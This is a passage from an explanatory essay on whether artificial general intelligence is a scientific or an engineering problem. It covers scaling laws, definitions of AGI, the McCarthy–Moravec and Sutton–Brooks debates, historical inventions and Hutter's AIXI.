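# Is artificial general intelligence a scientific problem or an engineering problem?

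## What the question means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for when a system qualifies, and they disagree about what the AI of 2026 lacks. Some think developers already have the right methods and need only more computing power, data and refinement. Others think AGI requires something nobody has yet invented or explained.

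An engineering problem is one that known methods can solve with enough resources, refinement and testing, such as building a taller skyscraper. A scientific problem needs an explanation or principle that nobody has yet. For example, physicists still cannot fully explain why some ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. A third kind, the design problem, is to choose and combine known components so that the whole system does what its builders want.

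The meaning of AGI has changed over time. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces the term to a small group of researchers who adopted it as a rallying term during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when scientists could lose their reputations by talking about thinking machines. They used it to mean a system with a broad range of abilities, however well it performed each one. By that standard, a pocket calculator is too narrow to count despite its superhuman arithmetic, while the first large language models were broad even though they were clumsy. Many people now use AGI to mean a machine cleverer than any human. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be close. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

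### How developers build a large language model

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. They then compare the prediction with the token that follows and calculate a penalty. The penalty grows as the probability given to the right token falls, from about 0.7 at one half to about 4.6 at one in a hundred. A procedure called gradient descent shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the cycle repeats over trillions of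 tokens. As Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on hand-picked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Developers can also use extra computation when the model answers, by letting it write out a long series of intermediate steps or make several attempts. This can improve the answer a great deal without changing the parameters.

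Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, points out that all these stages stay within a family of possible models fixed by the network design, the list of tokens and the maximum length of input. Training moves the parameters around within that family, and extra computation only changes how a model produces answers. To get outside the family, engineers have to alter the design, for instance by adding an external memory. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, similarly notes that people choose the training data, the layers and their connections, the training task, the measure of progress and a dozen other things, while the machine adjusts parameters.

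A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error after pretraining falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). Each time they multiply the compute by the same factor, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by roughly the same fraction. So progress is predictable, but each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has gone further, saying that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that this assumes intelligence lies on a scale with equal steps, which nobody has shown. The objection is fair, because the law predicts error at guessing text, and a separate argument is needed to connect that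 with general intelligence.

### Four claims that the debate runs together

The scale claim is that making existing kinds of systems bigger is enough to reach general intelligence. *Position* (2026) quotes a 2022 version from Google DeepMind, which says that scaling data, compute and parameters can produce an agent that handles many tasks and adapts to more with little extra data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes and rejects the strong form, in which the statistical patterns of large and varied datasets already contain the structure of general intelligence, and a big enough model will extract it. The book objects that a transformer with 70 billion parameters does not become a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no questions) when given a problem that a decision tree would solve better. That is true, but a language model with access to a computer can write a decision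 tree and run it.

That reply already relies on the design claim that known parts must be combined into a better system. *Position* supports this claim and argues for systems of cooperating agents rather than a single ever-larger model, because the gains from scaling are diminishing. This is weaker support than it looks, since diminishing returns are part of the scaling law. They mean that each further gain takes more resources, but they don't show that progress will stop short of AGI.

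The invention claim is that someone must find a new method, even if nobody understands why it works. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière suggests two things that may be missing. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills. ChatGPT does not update its core parameters directly from what users type. The other is data efficiency, the ability to learn from less data. Millière describes an image generator that could draw a pelican riding a bicycle but kept producing the same picture when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed scene at once. This anecdote about one model illustrates the gap he means, but it is weak evidence for it.

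The theory claim is that we need a theory of intelligence before AGI can be built. Thomas holds that progress toward AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited". Roitblat says that the field has many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it.

AGI is an engineering problem if the scale claim is right, a scientific problem if the theory claim is right, and in a category of its own if the design claim is right. The invention claim fits none of these three categories, because it holds that known methods fall short but that a solution could be found before an explanation. When the debate has only two sides, science and engineering, people who hold the invention claim tend to be counted with whichever side they happen to be arguing alongside.

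### Invention and understanding can come apart

Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796. His method worked, but he invented it without understanding why it worked, decades before the germ theory of disease and about a century before anyone discovered viruses.

The reverse also happens, and Roitblat gives an example from AI's past. Researchers knew that a neural network with a single layer could learn to solve only certain problems, and that networks with several layers could solve harder ones. But they had no procedure for training networks with several layers, so this knowledge was of little practical use until backpropagation provided one. Backpropagation adjusts each parameter according to its share in the error.

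So showing that scaling is not enough does not show that we need a science of intelligence. One would also have to rule out a better combination of existing parts, and then an invention reached by luck or patience. Roitblat's examples of the insights that AI has needed are backpropagation and the idea of treating chess as a search through a tree of moves. Both were inventions that required no theory of intelligence, so they support the claim that AGI needs invention, not his claim that it needs a theory. He also argues that without a theory nobody can tell whether a capable system is using general intelligence or some narrower trick. That is a reason for needing a theory to recognise AGI, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs one to build it.

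### The answer depends on the definition of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The scale and design claims look strongest under this definition, because "most" allows gaps in ability and the definition doesn't limit how many examples a system needs to learn a job such as bookkeeping. If a system cannot remember last week, engineers can attach a database. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that a system can displace workers because it costs less, whether or not it matches human cognition. The definition is still vague about how much supervision the system may have, and about the quality and cost of its work.

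Stricter definitions require a system to do every task a person can do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), wants a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft speaks of human performance "at all tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) asks which human they mean: the best one at each task, a random one, or an average of everybody. Under any of these standards, a system that persistently falls short at one task does not qualify.

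*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and explicitly excludes economic value. It scores ten mental abilities at up to 10% each, using methods adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. Mathematics rose from 4% to the full 10%, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems from 0% to 7%. Both models scored 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. These scores are now a year old and don't cover later systems. If such a memory gap lasted, it would be a strong argument for the invention claim under this definition, but it might be only a nuisance under OpenAI's.

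François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests for AI, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it has had. By this definition, a model that becomes competent after reading much of the internet is less intelligent than one that needs only a handful of examples. Training on more data is therefore not enough to establish the scale claim. Its defenders have to show that larger models learn unfamiliar skills from less experience, as DeepMind promised in its 2022 statement.

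Aguilera Briones used several such definitions to test the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only where the standard was performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, and there was not enough evidence to judge it under the economic definition. Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern is plausible.

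A definition can also settle the dispute in advance. Thomas defines AGI as a system capable of creating and improving explanatory knowledge without limit. If the system must be able to go beyond the family of models its designers gave it, then scaling within that family fails almost by definition, and much of the theory claim's force comes from this requirement. Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument, however. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition.

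### What would count as evidence

Many definitions of AGI deliberately ignore how a system works. A 2023 analysis of nine definitions, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), concluded that capabilities matter rather than the processes behind them. That is a reasonable way to define AGI, but the four claims are about how to achieve it, and a system's success at a task is little evidence about that.

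Roitblat's example is a chequerboard missing two opposite corners, both red. The question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer can try every arrangement and report that none works. Someone else may notice that it can't be done because each domino covers one red square and one black, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black. Both give the same correct answer, but only the second solver can immediately answer the question for a board of any size. Inferring insight from the answer alone is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because it assumes that if insight would produce this answer, the answer must have come from insight.

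Roitblat is right that a single test score cannot reveal the method behind it, but he overstates the point when he concludes that no test result can. A series of well-chosen tests can give evidence of the method. For example, a tester can give two solvers a much larger board and see which one slows down.

A second ambiguity is why a new model scores higher than an earlier one. Its developers may have used more compute, better data, a different training method and new surrounding software all at once, and the score doesn't show which of these caused the improvement. Useful evidence comes from comparisons that change one of them and hold the rest fixed.

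| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More scale is enough | A weak ability improves steadily as compute grows and the method stays the same, on unfamiliar tasks too | The ability stays flat through several large increases in compute |
| Known parts need a better system | The same model gains the ability when developers change only its memory, tools or surrounding software | The gain vanishes on tasks that the system's designers did not anticipate |
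| A new method is needed | A new training method produces an ability that the old one does not reach even with far more compute | The old method catches up once it gets more compute |
| A theory must come first | A principle predicts which designs will prove general, and designs based on it succeed where trial and error failed | Someone builds AGI by trial and error, with no such principle in hand |

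Some rows are easier to test than others. A plateau in scaling would count against the scale claim but wouldn't favour any of the other three over the rest, although critics of scaling often treat it as evidence for the one they prefer. The theory claim is the hardest to support in advance, because the required principle does not yet exist. It is also the only one of the four that AGI's arrival alone could refute, if people could agree that AGI had arrived.

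## What the history of AI and of other technologies shows

Nobody has built AGI yet, so people who argue about how it will come about often point to past solutions to hard problems. Some of these examples come from the roughly seventy-year history of AI, and others from older technologies such as the steam engine and the aeroplane.

### McCarthy, Moravec and the factor of a million

In April 1975 John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum on what ARPA, the American defence agency that funded much of the field's research, should understand about AI. He was confident that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can do, because he thought that intelligence is a mechanism and that people can program a computer to carry out any mechanism they understand. But he called understanding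 intelligence "an extremely difficult scientific problem" and said that nobody could yet draw up a development programme with a good chance of producing general intelligence by a given date. He compared the difficulty to that of making an artificial animal out of DNA, with chosen properties, that would breed true.

McCarthy thought that ordinary development could soon produce useful things, such as machine vision good enough for factories. But he wanted theory for general intelligence. His plan was to work out first what a machine needs to know about the world, and then how it should search for answers.

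His student Hans Moravec thought the field lacked something much cruder, namely computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated in two ways how far computers lagged behind nervous systems. For vision, he assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand layers of simple operations (such as detecting an edge) to signals from a million optic nerve fibres ten times a second, which makes ten billion operations a second. Stanford's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, or about 6,000 points a second, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each change state a thousand times a second, compared this with the rate at which a PDP-10 changes state, and again got a factor of about a million.

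Moravec expected the price of electronics, which had been falling tenfold every five years, to fall even faster, so that within ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain. He complained that influential colleagues wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and looked down on the idea that its problems were "essentially engineering ones of scale and complexity". He wrote that with enough power, anything will fly. But he also expected "occasional insights into sub-problems", so this early statement of the engineering view leaves room for invention.

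McCarthy replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it with good enough programs. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. This was a large concession because Moravec had argued mostly about the shortest path. Moravec had accepted that working from first principles was honourable science, but objected that it was slow.

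McCarthy argued that if a computer's only fault is that it is slow, it should still finish the task eventually. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. So if brute force could solve vision, someone should have been able to show it working on a single picture. Nobody did, presumably because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

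Moravec's essay partly answers this. He wanted more computing power largely so that researchers could compare competing schemes by experiment. At two days a picture, a researcher can run fewer than 200 trials a year, whereas a machine a million times faster finishes one in a sixth of a second. Engineers eventually got good visual operations in roughly this way, by having neural networks adjust themselves over millions of example pictures.

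McCarthy's claim that the computers of 1976 were powerful enough to run an intelligent program now looks very doubtful. The PDP-10 in Moravec's calculation had a little over a megabyte of memory, and a language model with a billion parameters, small by today's standards, needs several hundred times that. Nobody has come close to writing a far smaller program that is intelligent, although there is no proof that it is impossible.

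Moravec's dates did badly too. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, went through his own changes of mind.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second for a human brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | In about twenty years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories |
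| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

Moravec's predicted dates for human-level AI slipped at first because no AI programme on the scale of Apollo arrived. His estimate of the computing power required rose because he changed the calculation. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg worked from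 the connections between groups of neurons and got a figure a hundred times higher than the paper's.

The hardware did arrive roughly on Moravec's last schedule. In the 2020s a graphics card costing less than $2,000 can do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, but nobody can buy one and run a human-level mind on it. His figure covered running a mind and left out the learning. Developers have used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a leading language model, which would keep that graphics card busy for about 3,000 years. (Later forecasts based on brain-scale computation try to count the learning as well.)

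McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were too few. Backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, and the transformer followed about thirty years later. Moravec was right that nobody would get far without enormously more computing power. Moravec recalls that McCarthy used to joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The advances that made today's systems possible are inventions that don't look like the work of a Newton or an Einstein, and people still argue about why some of them work. McCarthy could reply that AGI isn't here yet and may still need scientists like that.

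### Chess, speech, Go and Cyc

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, says that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The evidence comes from *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), which reports that the computers available to a typical AI project stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as prices. Researchers used ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. The available power then rose to 100 million instructions a second by 1997, and within a few years machines could read text, recognise speech and steer themselves across the country.

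The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that progress in Moravec's examples would track hardware even if most of AI depended on something else. The examples were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, and many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there. They chose fields where they thought the bottleneck was how much the program knew. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster hardware would help anyone collect that knowledge, Moravec admitted that a sudden large increase in computing power would expose other bottlenecks, but maintained that computing power was the limiting factor for the time being.

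Chess is the best evidence for Moravec's view. He wrote that going from a hopeless chess program to one that beat the world champion took forty years, "a handful of good ideas", stores of openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But the ideas were not trivial. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about computing, notes that IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997 and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture something, was critical in the second game against Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also could do nothing except play chess, so it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

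The usual history of speech recognition begins with a competition that the same defence agency (by then called DARPA) sponsored in the 1970s. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) writes that some systems relied on human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, while others were statistical and did much more computation, and that the statistical systems won. The statistical systems used hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds a speaker is making, each of which produces various audible signals with some probability. Engineers estimate the probabilities from recordings, and the computer searches for the most likely chain.

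The real contest was less clear-cut. Harpy, the speech system that did best when the programme ended in 1976, searched one large network into which its builders had compiled hand-written knowledge of grammar and pronunciation. Fully statistical systems took over in the following decade. They relied on hidden Markov models, a mathematical method from the 1960s without which nobody could have used the extra computing power so well. Progress in speech recognition therefore depended on both theory and computing power, although the theory was about probability rather than intelligence.

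Computers took about twenty years longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. A Go player has far more legal moves to consider at each turn, and nobody could write down a good formula for judging a position, so copying Deep Blue didn't work. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, Lee Sedol, in 2016 by combining search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions, partly by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and mastered chess as well, without any of the features Deep Blue used to judge positions. Nielsen guesses that the same method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He says he has no evidence for this, but it is a good guess, since AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialised chips that didn't exist then.

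Cyc tested the view of the people Hanson described, who thought AI lacked knowledge. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Staff wrote facts and rules by hand, such as that a person who has died stays dead, in a formal logical language, and a program drew conclusions from them. Over decades, they entered millions of statements. Companies bought some applications, but Cyc did not acquire anything like a person's common sense. Language models trained on text now handle most everyday common-sense questions without anyone entering the rules.

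Writers often count Cyc among the failures of the theory-minded side, and it does owe a lot to McCarthy's idea of putting knowledge into logic. But it was also a scaling project. Lenat had a method and expected it to succeed with enough staff and enough years, but adding human labour was not enough. That makes Cyc a slightly awkward argument for scaling language models, although unlike Cyc, they have improved a great deal, along measured curves, as developers added resources.

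### "The Bitter Lesson" and the work that people still do

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern in the history of AI research on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off. Then someone makes a breakthrough with an opposing approach that uses more computation, through search or learning. Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper while researchers plan as if the computing power they have will stay the same. He advises them to build in only general methods that can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered.

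Sutton argues against building in knowledge about a particular subject, such as rook placement or the shape of the vocal tract. He doesn't object to inventing new general methods, and he doesn't say that scale is enough, though people often read his essay that way. In the passage on speech, he says that the waste of researchers' time became clear when computing became cheap "and a means was found to put it to good use", and finding that means took invention. His lesson is therefore about what sort of thing researchers should invent, and it is compatible with the view that the right general method for AGI is still missing.

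The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that AI still relied on human design. Convolutional networks, which have been very successful at labelling images, apply the same detectors at every position in a picture. People built that in because they knew that an object can appear anywhere. Brooks reckoned that making the network learn this would have increased the computation needed for training "by many orders of magnitude". People also choose the network, assemble the training pictures and label them. He called it "sleight of hand" to count only the knowledge written into the program and ignore this other work.

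Brooks thought the networks performed worse where they lacked such design. One network, trained for self-driving cars, misclassified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's real colour in changing light. He added that machines need far more examples than people do. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts at the time, compared with about 20 for a brain. His "better lesson" was to consider everything a solution requires, and every solution so far had required "substantial amounts of human ingenuity".

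Sutton and Brooks hardly dispute the facts. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution. They disagree about how much this matters, and developments since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reproduces an account by Samuel Albanie, who spent months at Oxford designing special network structures for vision. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation beat his approach so thoroughly that he spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock. This is one researcher's account, but many people in computer vision could tell a similar one. Brooks also called the rising cost of training unsustainable, but companies have since paid vastly more than anyone was paying then.

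Brooks's observation about where the human work goes holds up better. Developers of language models put enormous effort into choosing data, writing tasks for reinforcement learning and designing scoring procedures. Someone who thinks that AGI is a design problem can accept everything Sutton says about chess and still point to this work. Brooks's complaint about examples is also unresolved, and it concerns the same gap that worries Millière and Chollet.

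Nielsen raises a different difficulty. Even if general methods "ultimately" win, a researcher doesn't know whether that will take five years or fifty, and Deep Blue's hybrid design was the right one for 1997. He also doubts the choice of examples. According to the physicist Kyle Cranmer, ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless on some physics problems until someone builds in the symmetries that the theory supplies. Better mathematics has also brought more progress than faster chips in splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody calls that AI, and Nielsen suspects that people use the name mainly for problems on which hand-written methods did badly. If so, we should expect hand-written methods to have a bad record in AI.

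### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists gave the world metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists had to discard their theories to make further progress. Rahimi didn't want systems that affect healthcare and elections to rely on methods that nobody understands.

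Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and now doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he said that artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". In his own field, for example, researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favor of methods with proofs. Neural networks worked well in many situations, but nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

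That episode is real evidence against insisting on theory, and the loss was large, given what neural networks later achieved. But Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, does well to start where it is easiest to see and work outwards.

Rahimi and Recht were asking for less than LeCun feared. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they said that by rigour they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and that nobody needed to slow down. They wanted the kind of controlled experiment a physicist would run. One puzzle they raised is that, after engineers adjust a network's design so that the usual training procedure works on it, a procedure that reduces error on the training data faster can do worse on new data. An engineer who sees only the final score can't tell whether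 the design is good or merely suits the procedure. Another puzzle was batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network. Nobody could explain it, although they wrote that "it works amazingly well in practice".

The two also had to take back part of their talk. To show how fragile the methods were, they had presented a network whose training failed after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary bug, in which a setting of 0.999 became 1, causing the program to divide by zero. This small episode shows the kind of checking they had in mind, which needs no theory of intelligence.

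LeCun agreed that simple theorems would be welcome, but suggested that there may not be any for neural networks. Synced quotes his comparison with the three-body problem, in which no general formula gives the motion of three masses under each other's gravity. This is a serious point against the theory claim, because a principle that engineers could use to predict which designs will be intelligent might not exist. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Physicists know the equations for three bodies and can compute the motion step by step. People can also compute every step of a neural network's training, but they have no equation for what the network will have learned by the end.

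By the following spring, the two camps sounded similar. In a magazine article that Awesome Capital (2018) reposted, LeCun said "It's not alchemy, it's engineering" and Recht said the field needed both careful and adventurous work. Neither man was arguing about AGI. Rahimi and Recht wanted understanding to make systems reliable and researchers more productive. Someone could share that goal and still believe that trial and error will reach AGI first.

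### Steam engines, aeroplanes, bombs and transistors

LeCun gave five examples of inventions that came before the theory behind them: the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He didn't go into detail, and some support his point better than others.

The steam engine is the strongest example of a technology that came before the science explaining it. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. But Newcomen had earlier science to build on. His engine condensed steam to make a partial vacuum so that air pressure pushed the piston down, and experimenters had demonstrated the force of air pressure in the mid-1600s. The telescope is also a fair example, since Dutch spectacle makers had it in 1608 and Johannes Kepler explained how it worked about three years later.

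Radio is a poor example of a technology that preceded its theory. It came before information theory, as LeCun says, but it depended on James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the 1860s. Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves in the 1880s to test that theory, and Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in the 1890s. Similarly, Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, about a decade before engineers had electronic computers that could store their own programs. Both technologies came before one theory and after another, so whether theory came first depends on which theory one picks.

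The aeroplane is the most instructive example, partly because Moravec used it too. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without a mathematical theory of lift, which was only then taking shape in Germany and Russia. They relied instead on their own measurements. Their 1901 glider, designed from published tables, gave about a third of the lift they expected. That autumn they tested about 200 model wings in a small wind tunnel they had built. The glider they based on those results in 1902 flew well.

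This example is hard to count for either side. The Wright brothers couldn't explain lift, but by changing one thing at a time they had learned how much of it a given wing would produce at a given angle. That is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for. Scaling laws are the same kind of knowledge, except that the Wrights measured the lift they needed, while developers measure something other than the general intelligence they want.

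The aeroplane fits Moravec's slogan poorly. The Wrights' main rival was Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose machine had an engine of about 50 horsepower, compared with their 12. Langley's machine fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903. Moravec mentions Langley's steam-powered aircraft as a case of too little power, but Langley's unmanned steam models had flown well in 1896. His full-sized machine had more than enough power, but it lacked a strong enough frame, a reliable launch and anything like the Wrights' system of control.

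The fission bomb is the standard example of a technology for which the science came first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. By 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. By 1945 physicists understood fission so well that the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test of the design. Separating the uranium still took an enormous industrial effort, and the plutonium bomb needed both a new design and a test.

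The transistor again involved both science and engineering. The group at Bell Labs that made the first one in December 1947 relied on the quantum theory of solids, which physicists had worked out around 1930. Their early designs failed, and John Bardeen proposed that electrons were getting trapped at the surface of the material. He and Walter Brattain got a working device while experimenting on that surface, though they didn't fully understand how it worked. William Shockley then worked out the theory of a better kind of transistor before anyone had built one.

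Builders could improve steam engines and gliders step by step because even a bad engine pumped some water and even a bad glider glided a little, so they could see whether each change had helped. A lump of uranium too small for a bomb does not explode at all, and without a theory nobody would have known that there was anything to aim for. Present AI looks more like the glider, since language models do many things partly and get better when developers change them. The claim that AGI requires a theory would be much stronger if its supporters could name an ability that every design lacks completely until its developers find the right principle.

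### What such cases can show

The steam engine shows that people don't always need the theory before they can build a technology, and the fission bomb shows that they sometimes do. But such examples can't show how often each happens. To support LeCun's claim that the artifact "almost always" precedes its theory, one would need a fair sample of technologies, including those that people tried and failed to build. Lists of examples rarely include these failures, even famous ones such as the perpetual motion machine, which inventors tried for centuries to build by trial and error.

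Alchemy belongs among the failures, and Rahimi's comparison fits better than his argument required. The alchemists had real successes, but these were no evidence that they could make gold, because chemistry can't turn one element into another. That takes a nuclear reaction, which nobody knew about until the twentieth century. A critic of scaling could likewise argue that the usefulness of language models doesn't prove they are on the way to AGI. They may not be, but the comparison with alchemy isn't evidence of that. The alchemists never made even a little gold, whereas language models already do a good part of what people mean by general intelligence.

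Evolution produced the only known instance of human-level general intelligence, and it did so without understanding anything. Because there is no other instance, nobody could have selected this one to suit an argument. Moravec made the point about evolution at the start of his 1976 essay, and added that complex minds had appeared separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, which suggests that they are not so hard to produce. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he estimated that evolution needed at most about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including all the failures. McCarthy had already objected that evolution and design have different options, so what nature used is no guide to what engineers should use. That objection is sound, but it concerns the best route to general intelligence, while the theory claim is that there is no route at all without a theory. The evolution of octopuses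 and people is a strong reason to doubt that claim. It leaves open whether engineers could carry out anything like the same amount of trial and error, and whether the step from octopus-level to human-level intelligence, which happened only once, was a matter of luck.

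## Arguments from theories of intelligence

Some researchers argue about AGI from theory instead of history, asking what intelligence is and what a computer can learn. A sound argument of this kind could settle whether AGI is a scientific or an engineering problem before anyone builds it.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, claims that the theory of intelligence already exists. Around 2000 he defined AIXI, an imaginary agent that learns to act well in any world a computer could simulate. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he called it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. His premises are that intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments and that AIXI does this as well as any agent could. If both are true, we know what ideal intelligence is, and it seems to follow that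 only the engineering work of approximating it remains.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the first premise into a number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

π is the agent, and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. An agent scores high by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

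AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It lives through a series of cycles, and in each one it acts and then receives an observation and a reward. In cycle k it chooses its action by this rule, which Hutter gives in slightly fuller notation:

a<sub>k</sub> = arg max Σ … max Σ [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

The rule is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program q that fits everything the agent has done and seen so far, plus one possible future. Shorter programs, measured by their length ℓ(q), get more weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The square bracket is the reward the agent would collect in that future, up to its final cycle m. The alternating Σ and max operators average over what the environment might do next and pick the best action at each step, as a chess program does when it looks ahead.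 AIXI learns because programs drop out of the sum once they disagree with what it has seen. It also explores without a separate rule for curiosity, because expected reward already takes into account information that will probably be useful later.

No computer can carry out this calculation. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many environments, programs and sequences of events to consider. Some of the programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. A computer therefore can't always tell whether a program is about to produce the right history or will run forever. Hutter says AIXI is only "limit-computable", which means a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but could not know when it had settled.

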